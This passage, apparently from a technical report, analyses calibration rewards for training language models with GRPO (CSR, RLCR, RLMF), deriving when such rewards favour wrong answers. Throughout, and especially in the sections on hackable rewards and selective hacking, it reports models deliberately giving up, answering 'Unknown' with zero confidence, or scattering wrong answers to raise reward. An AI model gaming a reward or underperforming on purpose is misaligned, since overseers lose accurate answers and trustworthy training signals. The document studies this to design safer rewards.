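Both expected losses are lowest at c = p, but their minimum values differ. The group-rate loss averages K − 1 independent results before squaring, which divides the variance of a single result by K − 1, whereas the pairwise loss averages after squaring and keeps the full variance. In any group, the pairwise loss exceeds the group-rate loss by exactly ĝ(1 − ĝ). For p = 0.6 and K = 8, an honest model has an expected loss of 0.24 with the pairwise target and about 0.034 with the group rate.

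| Agreement probability p | Pairwise target, any K | Group rate, K = 8 | Group rate, K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.036 | 0.008 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.034 | 0.008 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More rollouts weaken the incentive under a group-rate target but not under a pairwise one. RLMF's faithfulness reward uses a group rate, so with 31 siblings and a weight of 12, an honest model could gain at most about 0.1 by removing the variance, compared with 1 for a correct answer.

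It is even possible to remove the variance term altogether. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule guarantees correct forecasts when forecasts can influence outcomes without restriction. They propose estimating the unavoidable part of the loss and subtracting it. Applied to a group of rollouts, their correction for the Brier score gives

(c − ĝ)² − ĝ(1 − ĝ)/(K − 2),

whose expected value is exactly (c − p)². This needs at least two siblings. A forecaster who predicts a single election gives the principal only one outcome, which is too few to estimate a variance, but a group of rollouts provides several.

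With this correction, an honest model has the same expected loss at every p. Extreme agreement could still help a model that is not perfectly honest, because a model must know its own p to state the right confidence. A policy that always gives the same answer when asked the same question can state a confidence of 1 on every question, and that confidence will always be right.

### When the incentive reaches the answers

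A model can increase its reward by making its agreement extreme only if the reward affects the answer tokens as well as the confidence tokens. The target must also be recomputed from the current policy, since an agreement rate recorded before training doesn't change when the answers do. RLMF, as Liu and colleagues train it, meets both conditions. Training methods that separate the learning signals for answers and confidence fail the first condition, and those that freeze the target fail the second.

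How training computes its gradient also matters. Oesterheld and colleagues distinguish two ways to train a forecaster that influences the outcome. If training samples an outcome and adjusts the report to score better while holding that outcome fixed, the forecasts converge to honest ones under suitable conditions. If training uses policy gradients, which reinforce a report according to the score that followed it, the gradient also includes the report's effect on the outcome, so training pushes the forecaster toward the highest-scoring report, whether or not it is honest.

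GRPO is a policy-gradient method, but it credits each rollout only with its own reward and not with its effect on the rewards of its siblings. As a result, it does not simply climb towards the nearest extreme. With a pairwise target, a rollout that states confidence c and gives an answer of probability p has an expected score of

−c² + (2c − 1)p,

which is the Brier score multiplied out. Suppose that a policy gives one answer 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. If it states 0.9 for both, the expected scores are −0.33 and −0.49, so GRPO on average reinforces the more common answer. If it states 0.2 for both, they are −0.40 and −0.28, and the rarer answer gains. With honest confidences of 0.6 and 0.4, both scores are −0.24 and there is no average push in either direction, although always giving the same answer would earn a perfect score.

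Honest confidence reports don't generally stop the reward from changing which answers the model gives. If one answer has a probability of 0.6 and four others have 0.1 each, honest scores are −0.24 for the common answer and −0.09 for each rare one, so GRPO reinforces the rare answers. Switching to a group-rate target with K = 8 shrinks this difference from 0.15 to about 0.02. But it doesn't shrink the difference for the overconfident policy that states 0.9 for both of its answers. The more common answer still scores 0.16 higher, because a rollout can narrow the gap between c and p by changing its answer as well as its confidence.

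## The optima of a reward that matches agreement to correctness

Under CSR, a model can raise its calibration reward only by changing its answers so that correct rollouts agree more or wrong ones agree less. Yu and colleagues have warned since the first version of their paper, from May 2026, that this reward can lower accuracy when used alone. They first based the warning on a mean-field approximation with logarithms. In a November 2026 revision, they replaced it with an exact formula in which the reward is linear in agreement. The two formulas have the same optima but differ considerably between those points.

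### The mean-field derivation

Take one pair of rollouts, and let s stand for whether rollout j agrees with its sibling (1 or 0) and Q for whether it is correct. The cross-entropy is

CE(s, Q) = −[Q ln s + (1 − Q) ln(1 − s)].

Each pair therefore contributes ln s to the reward of a correct rollout and ln(1 − s) to that of a wrong one.

The mean-field step replaces s by its average, p, which is the probability that a fresh rollout would agree with rollout j. Every sibling then contributes the same amount, so a correct rollout has a reward of ln p and a wrong one has a reward of ln(1 − p). If α is the share of correct rollouts in the group, the group's average reward is

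r̄ ≈ α E[ln p | correct] + (1 − α) E[ln(1 − p) | incorrect],

where each E is an average over the rollouts of that kind. Suppose that a policy gives the correct answer with probability 1/4 and each of five wrong answers with probability 0.15, and that α is also 1/4. The formula gives 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.85, or about −0.47. Most of the shortfall from the maximum of 0 comes from the correct rollouts, which agree with too few others.

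Yu and colleagues derive two degenerate regimes from this formula. When α is close to 0, the second term has nearly all the weight, and it is highest when wrong rollouts never agree. In what they call the divergence regime, the model produces answers that all differ and are mostly wrong, so it looks uncertain and is unreliable. When α is close to 1, the first term has nearly all the weight, and it is highest when every rollout gives the same answer. In the convergence regime, the model repeats one answer and its accuracy stops improving.

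### The exact formula

The mean-field step would be harmless if the reward were linear in s, but it puts an average inside a logarithm. In an actual group, every s is 0 or 1, so a clipped pair can contribute only two values. Both fit the expression

ln ε + c·1[s = Q], where c = ln((1 − ε)/ε).

Here c is the factor of 13.8 that separates the clipped form from the normalised one. Averaging the expression over the siblings and then over the group gives the exact decomposition in the revised paper:

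r̄ = ln ε + c[α p̄_C + (1 − α)(1 − p̄_I)].

Here p̄_C is the average agreement rate of the correct rollouts, and p̄_I is the average for the wrong ones. The formula holds for a single group of any size. The part in square brackets is the average of the normalised reward.

The policy in the example has an expected normalised average of 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.70. In clipped form, it is −4.1, almost nine times as far below the maximum as the mean-field value. The next table uses a single correct rollout to show where the difference comes from.

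| Agreement probability p | Mean-field reward, ln p | Exact expected reward, clipped | Exact expected reward, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −12.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −6.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | −1.4 | 0.9 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The approximation is right at p = 1 and at p = ε, but too high everywhere between them. It also misrepresents the incentives. For correct answers, the exact clipped reward rises at the same rate at every p, whereas the logarithm rises steeply when p is small and flattens as p approaches 1, which wrongly suggests that the incentive is strongest when correct answers are still rare. For wrong answers, the exact reward falls by 1.2 whether agreement rises from 1 to 10 per cent or from 90 to 99 per cent. The logarithm gives a fall of about 0.1 in the first case and 2.3 in the second, which wrongly suggests a severe penalty for near-unanimity.

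Although their curves differ in shape, both formulas reward agreement among correct rollouts and penalise it among wrong ones. Both reach their maximum when all rollouts are correct, or when all are wrong and no two agree. Both also give a correct rollout with p = 0.3 a lower reward than a wrong one with p = 0.2, because 0.3 is less than 1 − 0.2 and the logarithm preserves that order.

### "Regardless of correctness"

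In the approximate reward, the term for correct rollouts, α ln p, increases with p however small α is. If the agreement of correct and wrong rollouts could vary independently, this reward would be highest, for any α between 0 and 1, with p = 1 for the correct ones and p = 0 for the wrong ones. Taken literally, then, the first version is wrong to add that, as α approaches 0, driving p towards 0 for every rollout maximises this reward "regardless of correctness".

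In the approximation, correct rollouts still matter when accuracy is low. The slope of α ln p is α/p. If the correct answer has a single meaning and the judge is consistent, a correct rollout's p is the policy's accuracy, so α/p is about 1 whether the accuracy is 5 per cent or 50 per cent. In the exact formula, the corresponding slope in the normalised reward is α, which becomes negligible at low accuracy. The claim that wrong rollouts dominate at low accuracy therefore holds better for the exact formula, which replaced the approximation.

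The same link between agreement and accuracy explains why the warning is still justified. A model cannot make its correct rollouts agree more without giving the correct answer more often, and when accuracy is low, each rollout that changes from wrong to correct moves into the lower-scoring group. A policy that is right 5 per cent of the time and never repeats a wrong answer has an average normalised reward of 0.9525. It would get 1 if it never gave the correct answer and still never repeated a wrong one, so the average reward in this regime penalises a little accuracy rather than ignoring correctness.

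At the other extreme, where α is close to 1, the reward can drive p towards 1 only for correct rollouts, not "everywhere" as the first version says. A wrong answer's agreement probability is at most the policy's error rate, which goes to 0 as accuracy goes to 1. The single repeated answer must also be the correct one, because a group that unanimously repeats a wrong answer has α = 0 and a normalised average of 0, the lowest possible. So the convergence regime is much less harmful than the name "collapse" suggests, since the model has no accuracy left to gain on that question. In the divergence regime, by contrast, the model can get the maximum reward without ever being right.

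### Correct rollouts rank last in every mixed group

Yu and colleagues use a counterexample in the revised appendix to show that the calibration reward isn't enough by itself. In it, one rollout is correct and the other K − 1 are wrong and all different. The correct rollout agrees with none of the others and gets a normalised reward of 0, while each wrong one gets 1, so GRPO makes the only correct answer less likely.

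This is the most extreme case of what happens in every group with both correct and wrong rollouts. The proof below was worked out for this report and doesn't appear in the paper. It assumes that the judge is transitive, meaning that if it finds A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C, it also finds A equivalent to C. Since the correct rollouts all match the reference answer, they then form one cluster with no wrong rollouts in it.

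Suppose that a group has n_c correct rollouts, and take a wrong rollout from a cluster of size n_m.

- A correct rollout agrees with n_c − 1 of its K − 1 siblings, so its reward is (n_c − 1)/(K − 1).
- The wrong rollout agrees with n_m − 1 siblings, so its reward is 1 − (n_m − 1)/(K − 1), or (K − n_m)/(K − 1).
- The wrong rollout's reward is therefore higher by (K − n_m − n_c + 1)/(K − 1).

The two clusters share no rollouts, so n_c + n_m is at most K. The difference is therefore at least 1/(K − 1), which is always positive. It reaches its maximum of 1 when n_c = n_m = 1, the case used in the paper's counterexample.

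| Group of eight | Reward of each correct rollout | Reward of each wrong rollout | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 wrong, all different | – | 1 | 1 |
| 1 correct, 7 different wrong answers | 0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 4 correct, 4 different wrong answers | 0.43 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 4 correct, 4 with the same wrong answer | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 7 correct, 1 wrong | 0.86 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 8 correct | 1 | – | 1 |
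| 8 with the same wrong answer | – | 0 | 0 |

Because all correct rollouts in a mixed group share the lowest reward, they all have negative advantages. The size of the gap between rewards can matter little, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight rollouts correctly say that The Smurfs had nine seasons and the other two both say eight, the rewards are 5/7 for the correct rollouts and 6/7 for the wrong ones. These differ by only 1/7, yet the advantages are −0.58 and +1.73, which are the advantages a correctness reward would give with the signs reversed. The same reversal occurs whenever all the wrong clusters have the same size, because the group then contains only two reward values and normalisation removes the effect of the distance between them.

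According to the revised appendix, neither extreme regime directly rewards a change from a wrong meaning to the correct one. A similar count shows the same at every accuracy. A wrong rollout that switched to the correct answer would agree with the n_c rollouts that were already correct and receive n_c/(K − 1). This is never more than the (K − n_m)/(K − 1) it received before, and the two are equal only if the group contains no third answer.

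Transitivity also weakens one of the paper's explanations of how CSR works. Yu and colleagues show that, between two correct rollouts, the one with more agreement receives the larger advantage, and they conclude that CSR concentrates credit on consistent correct answers. But with a transitive judge, all correct rollouts in a group have the same agreement rate, so none can receive a larger advantage for being more consistent. The calibration reward can then differ only between correct and wrong rollouts, where it is higher for the wrong ones, and among wrong rollouts, where it is higher for the rarer ones.

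A real judge's verdicts need not be transitive. Yu and colleagues judge each pair once and use the verdict for both rollouts, which makes the verdicts symmetric but doesn't ensure that they are consistent across three answers. Suppose that the reference answer is "1 October 1998", one rollout says "October 1998" and seven say "1998". A judge might accept "October 1998" as equivalent to the reference and to "1998", but reject "1998" as an answer to the question. All eight rollouts would then agree with each other, so the correct one would get a reward of 1 and the seven wrong ones would get 0. Such inconsistencies can reverse the ranking, but they can also make it worse by splitting the correct rollouts into groups that don't match each other.

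### The average reward at each level of accuracy

The ranking compares rollouts within a group, but the average reward shows which policies are best overall. Let a be the probability that the policy gives the correct answer, and suppose that its wrong answers are so scattered that they practically never agree. A correct rollout then has an expected normalised reward of a, and a wrong one has a reward of 1. The expected group average is

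a·a + (1 − a)·1 = 1 − a(1 − a).

The best average reward is a symmetrical U-shaped function of accuracy. It is 1 when the model is never right, falls to 0.91 at an accuracy of 0.1, 0.81 at 0.25 and a minimum of 0.75 at 0.5, then rises back to 1 when the model is always right. A model that is right 10 per cent of the time can therefore get the same average reward as one that is right 90 per cent of the time. The curve equals the best expected Brier score plus 1, so rewarding agreement with correctness favours extreme accuracies, just as the Brier score does for a forecaster who can influence the outcome.

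The mean-field formula gives a ln a for the same policies. This is also highest at accuracies of 0 and 1, but it is lowest at 0.37. Under this approximation, becoming more accurate therefore raises the average reward once accuracy exceeds 0.37, but the correct threshold is one half.

The dip in the middle comes from pairs with one correct and one wrong rollout, which are most common when accuracy is one half. Because the two answers disagree, the wrong rollout earns a reward of 1 and the correct one earns 0, so the pair averages one half. Two correct rollouts average 1, as do two different wrong ones. Yu and colleagues describe the aim of the reward as making each rollout's expected agreement match its correctness, but a correct rollout's expected agreement is the model's accuracy, a, which matches only if the model is always right. A model that answers correctly 60 per cent of the time cannot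 meet this aim, even though 60 per cent agreement would equal its accuracy.

When wrong answers are not fully scattered, the average is lower. If wrong answer m has probability q_m, the expected average is

1 − a(1 − a) − Σ q_m².

For a fixed accuracy, this average is highest when the model spreads its errors as widely as possible, which separates correct answers from wrong ones as CSR is meant to do. With k equally likely wrong answers and no correct ones, the average is 1 − 1/k, so a model that is always wrong can get close to the maximum on a free-form question but not on one with few possible answers. On a yes-or-no question there is only one wrong answer, and the formula reduces to a. The average calibration reward then equals the average correctness reward, so it seems safe in this case.

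### Why training need not reach the optimum at full accuracy

This reward is not safe, because GRPO doesn't train on the group average. On a yes-or-no question, a group with six correct answers and two wrong ones has an average calibration reward of 0.75, and correcting one of the wrong answers would raise that to 0.875. But GRPO reinforces the two wrong answers, because each has a higher reward than the correct ones. A correct rollout raises the reward of every other rollout, since the correct ones agree with it and the wrong ones disagree, but it receives no credit for doing so.

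The same thing happens close to full accuracy. If all eight rollouts are correct, they all get a reward of 1, so a policy with a = 1 gets no learning signal and training stops. But if one rollout is wrong, it gets 1 and the seven correct ones get 6/7 each. The wrong rollout then has an advantage of +2.65 and each correct one has −0.38, which pushes the policy away from full accuracy. The average reward has a maximum at full accuracy, but training on the calibration reward alone doesn't bring the policy back there after a disturbance.

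Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, provide a way to follow such pushes over time. They treat each kind of answer as a competitor whose share grows if its average advantage exceeds that of the others. If b is the share of wrong answers and η is the learning rate, their mean-field equation for GRPO, without clipping or a KL penalty, is

db/dt = −η[b(1 − b)]²(A_correct − A_wrong),

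where each A is the average advantage of that kind of answer. They used the equation to study graders that make mistakes. A grader that is better than chance drives b to 0, and one that is worse than chance drives it to 1. When they trained Qwen-2.5-3B with GRPO on Python programming tasks and corrupted the grades deliberately, accuracy changed from rising to falling at about the predicted point.

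Their equation also applies to the calibration reward. With a transitive judge, the reward favours the wrong answers in every mixed group, so A_correct − A_wrong is negative and b grows from any starting value above 0. If the wrong answers also form clusters of equal size, the advantages match those from a grader that marks every correct answer wrong and every wrong answer correct, and the equation becomes db/dt = η[b(1 − b)]^(3/2). Full accuracy is an unstable equilibrium and zero accuracy is a stable one, which fits the collapse Yu and colleagues observed when they trained with the calibration reward alone.

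However, a model can move away from full accuracy slowly. According to this equation, wrong answers spread about 127 times more slowly when they make up 1 per cent of answers than when they make up half. With groups of eight and 99 per cent accuracy, about 92 per cent of groups contain no wrong answer and so provide no signal. A model could stay near full accuracy on an easy question for a whole training run, which might look like convergence to an optimum even though the reward does not keep it there.

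Training that gives the rollouts shared credit would behave differently. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid et al., 2026) describes set reinforcement learning, in which each reward applies to a whole set of rollouts and every member receives the same signal. Orney and colleagues note that one can always rewrite such a reward as an expected reward for a single rollout, but this individual reward depends on the policy and so changes with it. *SPIRAL* (2026) likewise contrasts a shared signal with the separate advantages of ordinary reinforcement learning. In practice, *Poly-EPO* forms many small sets from one group of rollouts and credits each rollout with the average advantage of the sets that contain it.

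CSR's reward is a sum over pairs, so applying this method to it requires only sets of two. A correct rollout would share a score of 1 when paired with another correct one and a score of one half when paired with a wrong one, so its expected score would be (1 + a)/2. A scattered wrong rollout would have an expected score of 1 − a/2. The table compares these values with the separate rewards that GRPO uses.

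| Accuracy a | Separate credit: correct | Separate credit: scattered wrong | Shared credit: correct | Shared credit: scattered wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With shared credit, training follows the U-shaped curve uphill, pushing accuracy towards one if it starts above one half and towards zero if it starts below. Shared credit therefore makes the good optimum attractive but doesn't remove the bad one. On hard questions, where most rollouts are wrong, the model would still learn to scatter its answers.

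Removing the bad optimum requires a different reward. The objective in *Poly-EPO* multiplies a set's average correctness by its diversity, so a set of different wrong answers gets 0. ROAR, the method in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026), similarly adds a bonus for how closely a rollout's reasoning matches that of its siblings, but only if the final answer is correct. Applied to the agreement of answers, ROAR's rule would give a correct rollout an expected bonus of a and a wrong one 0. The average bonus would be a², which is highest only at full accuracy. But a wrong rollout would get 0 however many siblings repeated its mistake, so the rule would not penalize confident errors as CSR does.

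## What a correctness reward changes, and how large it must be

CSR's calibration reward alone would rank the correct rollouts last in any mixed group, so Yu and colleagues add a correctness reward of 1. The correct rollouts then rank first only if the calibration weight λ is small enough. Rewards for stated confidence have a very similar limit on the weight, above which a model can get more reward by answering wrongly on purpose than by trying to answer correctly.

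### The limit on λ in CSR

Take a group of K rollouts in which n_c are correct and n_m share some wrong answer. A correct rollout now receives 1 + λ(n_c − 1)/(K − 1), and a rollout with that wrong answer receives λ(K − n_m)/(K − 1). The correct one outranks the wrong one exactly when

λ(K − n_m − n_c + 1)/(K − 1) < 1.

The fraction that multiplies λ is the wrong rollout's reward advantage over a correct one when there is no correctness reward. It is never more than 1, so any λ below 1 gives correct answers higher rewards than wrong ones in every group. This holds even if the equivalence judge's verdicts are inconsistent, because the normalised calibration reward always lies between 0 and 1, so a correct rollout gets at least 1 and a wrong one at most λ. With the clipped form of the reward, whose range is 13.8 times as wide, the limit on λ would be about 0.07.

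λ can be larger in many groups. Its limit depends only on the total number of rollouts that give either of the two answers, as the table shows for groups of eight.

| n_c + n_m | The correct answer outranks the wrong one if λ is below |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 1.40 |
| 6 | 2.33 |
| 8 | 7.00 |

The first row covers groups in which only one rollout is correct and a wrong answer also occurs only once. The last row covers groups with only two different answers, as with a yes-or-no question.

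In the earlier example of two correct rollouts, three that answer X, and three stray wrong answers, the limit against the stray answers is 1.17. CSR's main schedule starts below this value and ends above it.

| Rollout | Reward, λ = 0.8 | Advantage, λ = 0.8 | Reward, λ = 1.2 | Advantage, λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (two) | 1.11 | +1.53 | 1.17 | +0.67 |
| X (three) | 0.57 | −1.05 | 0.86 | −1.29 |
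| Stray wrong answer (three) | 0.80 | +0.03 | 1.20 | +0.84 |

At λ = 1.2 the stray answers score highest, but the correct rollouts still have a positive advantage because the three X rollouts lower the average, so accuracy can still rise in this group. If X's three rollouts had also given three different answers, all six wrong rollouts would receive 1.20 and the two correct ones 1.17. After GRPO's normalisation, this gap of 0.03 would give the correct rollouts an advantage of −1.73 and the wrong ones +0.58. A λ above 1 is thus most harmful once the calibration reward has scattered the wrong answers.

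For a policy with accuracy a and fully scattered wrong answers, the expected reward is 1 + λa for a correct rollout and λ for a wrong one. The correct rollout has the higher expected reward if λ(1 − a) < 1. At λ = 1.2, this requires a > 1/6.

Lowering λ has no such effect on groups without a correct rollout. Every rollout in such a group gets a correctness reward of 0, and GRPO's normalisation cancels λ. A weight of 0.01 therefore gives practically the same advantages as a weight of 1, and the calibration reward still scatters the answers. If the model gets a question right 10 per cent of the time, 43 per cent of groups of eight are entirely wrong.

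### CSR's schedule

In Yu and colleagues' main runs, λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 along an S-shaped curve over 2,500 steps. It passes 1 at the halfway point and 1.17 by about step 1,830. From then on, a stray wrong answer outranks the correct one even when two of the eight rollouts are correct.

The revised paper explains that the schedule starts with λ below 1 because a lone correct rollout, which is common when accuracy is low, requires it. The weight then rises above 1 as correct rollouts become common. But average accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on the hardest questions, and Yu and colleagues' models still got only 24 to 30 per cent of HotpotQA answers right at the end of training. On a question with 10 per cent accuracy, two thirds of the groups that contain any correct rollout contain exactly one. In the second half of training, CSR ranks that rollout below any wrong answer that occurs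 only once.

For a larger model, Qwen3-14B, Yu and colleagues raised λ from 0.5 to 0.7, so the guarantee holds for the whole run. This schedule would also give the stray answers in the example a slightly negative advantage, since their reward exceeds the group average only when λ is above 7/9.

### Stated confidence and RLCR

The same calculation applies when a model states its confidence and the reward compares it with correctness. Damani and colleagues introduced such a method in July 2025 under the name reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). It adds the Brier score to the correctness reward y, so an answer with stated confidence c earns

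y − (c − y)².

Suppose a model is right with probability p and reports p as its confidence. Its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Unlike the Brier term −p(1 − p), which is U-shaped, p² increases with p from 0 to 1. A certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0, so an honest attempt with any chance of being right earns more.

With a weight λ on the Brier score, the honest model's expected reward is p − λp(1 − p), or p[1 − λ(1 − p)]. This exceeds 0 only if λ(1 − p) < 1, which is the condition for CSR with p in place of a. The conditions match because, when wrong answers are fully scattered, CSR's average total reward is the same expression plus the constant λ. A stray wrong answer in CSR then corresponds to a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence under the Brier score.

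The next table gives the expected reward of an honest model. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 in every column.

| Probability p of being right | Brier score alone | Correctness + Brier, λ = 1 | Correctness + Brier, λ = 2 | Correctness + logarithmic score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
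| 0.75 | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows that a weight of 1 on the logarithmic score is too large. The honest model's expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for every p between 0 and about 0.65. A model with a 60 per cent chance of being right would therefore get a higher expected reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it.

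Damani and colleagues state a theorem with two parts. For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is right. Among answers with confidence stated this way, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be right. They add that the result extends to any bounded proper scoring rule. If S(c, y) is the rule written as a loss, S(c, 1) − S(c, 0) must stay below some constant. This difference is the extra loss from being right rather than wrong at the same confidence c, and the correctness reward has to outweigh it. For the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2c, which is at most 1. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − c)/c), which is 4.6 at a confidence of 0.01 and grows without limit as c approaches 0.

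Only the penalty for giving a correct answer with low confidence needs a bound. The logarithmic score fails because it leaves this penalty unbounded. Its penalty for a confident wrong answer is also unbounded, but that does not harm accuracy.

The results of Damani and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-7B were largely consistent with the guarantee. On HotpotQA, RLCR's accuracy was 62.1 per cent, less than a percentage point below that of correctness training, and its ECE was only 0.03. On the six other datasets, RLCR was about two points more accurate than correctness training, and its ECE was 0.21, less than half that of correctness training.

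### Which rewards a model can hack

Tan and colleagues worked out in July 2026 which rewards of this kind are safe. They describe a reward scheme by two functions of the stated confidence, f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. For RLCR, f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² and g(c) = −c². A scheme is non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

- More confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
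- Whatever the probability of being right, reporting it honestly earns the highest expected reward.
- The expected reward of an honest model rises with its probability of being right.

The weak version of the definition also allows these quantities to stay the same. A plain correctness reward is weakly non-hackable because it ignores confidence, but RLCR meets the strict version. Tan and colleagues prove that the second condition implies the first, so only honesty and effort need checking.

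A scheme that fails the third condition is open to confidence reward hacking. Suppose that the Brier score has weight 2 and a model could get a question right 40 per cent of the time. If it tries its best and reports 0.4, it earns −0.08 on average. If it tries only one time in eight, writes gibberish otherwise and always reports 0.05, it earns −0.045 on average. If it never tries and reports 0, it earns 0, and all three strategies are perfectly calibrated.

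For a rule that rewards honesty, we can rule out such loopholes by checking that f(0) ≥ g(0), meaning that a right answer stated with zero confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. This is enough because the slope of the honest model's expected reward at p is f(p) − g(p), the amount by which a right answer earns more than a wrong one at that confidence. The expected reward is convex, so its slope is smallest at p = 0. With a weight λ on the Brier score, f(0) is 1 − λ and g(0) is 0, so every λ up to 1 passes. With the logarithmic score, f(c) falls to minus infinity as c approaches 0, so no positive weight passes unless the stated confidence has a minimum above 0.

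Tan and colleagues also define non-hackability over part of the confidence range, but the term can mislead. By their definition, the Brier score with weight 2 is non-hackable between 1/4 and 1, because an honest model's expected reward rises over that interval. But that reward stays below 0 until p reaches 1/2. A model with a 40 per cent chance of being right therefore gains by giving up, since it is free to report a confidence outside the interval.

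To build safe schemes, Tan and colleagues start from a quiz that Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), so a contestant should answer only if their chance of being right is at least t. At t = 0.8, for example, a wrong answer costs 4. Now imagine many such quizzes with different thresholds. A stated confidence c is an instruction to answer whenever t is at most c and to abstain otherwise. If w(t) ≥ 0 is the weight of the quiz with threshold t, the total rewards are

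f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) t/(1 − t) dt.

Other researchers had already built rewards this way. Tan and colleagues prove that every weakly non-hackable scheme has this form, apart from a constant added to the reward for right answers and another added to the reward for wrong ones, where the first must be at least as large as the second. The weight w(t) = 2(1 − t) gives RLCR. Weighting all t equally gives f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c), which punishes overconfidence without limit but still rewards effort. The choice of w(t) thus sets how harshly the reward treats overconfidence compared with underconfidence, without making the reward hackable.

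### Selective hacking in experiments

Damani and colleagues had tried hackable rewards but found no clear evidence of hacking on practical datasets. Tan and colleagues found such evidence when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a modified HotpotQA. Each question comes with ten passages, two of them relevant, and the researchers removed two of the ten. Easy questions keep both relevant passages, medium ones keep one, and hard ones keep neither, so the model has to answer the hard questions from what it has already learned. The table gives accuracy after training, in per cent.

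| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness + Brier, weight 1 (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness + Brier, weight 2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness + logarithmic, weight 1 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Correctness + logarithmic, weight 0.19 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 |
| Brier score alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With a Brier weight of 2, the model lost 16 per cent of its accuracy on easy questions and 54 per cent on hard ones, which is consistent with the prediction that giving up earns more reward when success is unlikely. The logarithmic score reduced accuracy more, consistent with its higher threshold of 0.65. At a weight of 0.19, the logarithmic score did not reduce accuracy. At this weight, a right answer earns more reward than a wrong one at every confidence the model could state, since the experiments did not allow confidences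 below 1/202. Late in training under hackable rewards, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence.

On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell from between 39 and 53 per cent to practically zero under both hackable rewards in the table. On the easier BigMath problems, the Brier score with weight 2 lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point at every difficulty level. This is surprising for the hard third of BigMath, where accuracy was only 32 per cent, well below the threshold of one half. Perhaps that average combines problems the model almost always solves with problems it almost never solves, in which case giving up on the latter would barely lower accuracy. Tan and colleagues do not establish exactly when hacking occurs.

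Safe schemes can also lose accuracy. The scheme with equal quiz weights is strictly non-hackable, but it reached only 33 per cent accuracy on the easy third of DeepMath, compared with 53 per cent for correctness training. At low confidence, its reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong one by about c, half the margin in RLCR, so a model that is rarely right and reports low confidence gains little extra reward from a right answer.

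### A margin for right answers

In RLCR that margin, f(c) − g(c), is 2c, which is zero at c = 0. If a model always states a confidence of 0, right and wrong answers both earn 0, so rewards within each group are equal and GRPO gets no training signal. The expected reward for confidence c and accuracy p is 2pc − c², and its derivatives with respect to p and c are both zero at p = 0 and c = 0. Training can stall at this point, even though it is far from the maximum that the theorem describes.

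In *The Confidence Dichotomy* (January 2026), Xuan, Zeng and colleagues found this problem in models that search a copy of Wikipedia before answering. They trained three models with a reward of correctness plus a weighted Brier score. At weight 1, which is RLCR's reward, accuracy was lower than with ordinary correctness training in eight of nine combinations of model and test set. The largest loss was on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, where Qwen2.5-3B got 22.3 per cent right instead of 43.1. The confidence scores looked excellent, with an ECE of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.94, so anyone judging by calibration measures alone would have favoured the worst model. At weight 1/3, accuracy never fell by more than about two percentage points.

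They also designed a margin-separated calibration reward, which pays

1 + β₁[1 − (1 − c)²] for a right answer and −β₂c² for a wrong one,

with β₁ and β₂ both positive. Every right answer earns at least 1 and every wrong one at most 0. Xuan and colleagues describe this as closing the "safe failure" loophole. With this reward, Qwen2.5-3B got 45.5 per cent of Natural Questions right, and none of the nine accuracies fell by more than 0.7 percentage points.

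The design is less different from a small Brier weight than it looks. If β₁ and β₂ have the same value β, dividing the reward by 1 + β gives correctness plus a Brier score of weight β/(1 + β). For β = 1/2 that weight is 1/3, so the two rewards differ only in scale. If β₁ and β₂ differ, the reward no longer favours honesty. The best confidence to state is then

c = β₁p/[β₁p + β₂(1 − p)],

which is 0.67 for a model that is right half the time if β₁ is twice β₂. The margin itself therefore comes from keeping the Brier weight below 1, and there is no need for separate coefficients.

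The accuracy losses at weight 1 are hard to reconcile with the results of Tan and colleagues, who used the same reward on the same 3B model and lost very little accuracy. Their model read passages in the prompt instead of searching for them, had a short round of supervised training first, and learned from advantages that were not divided by their standard deviation. Any of these differences might matter. A weight somewhat below 1 is the cautious choice because it preserves the incentive for honesty and still rewards a right answer more than a wrong one, even at zero confidence.

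### The price is reference answers

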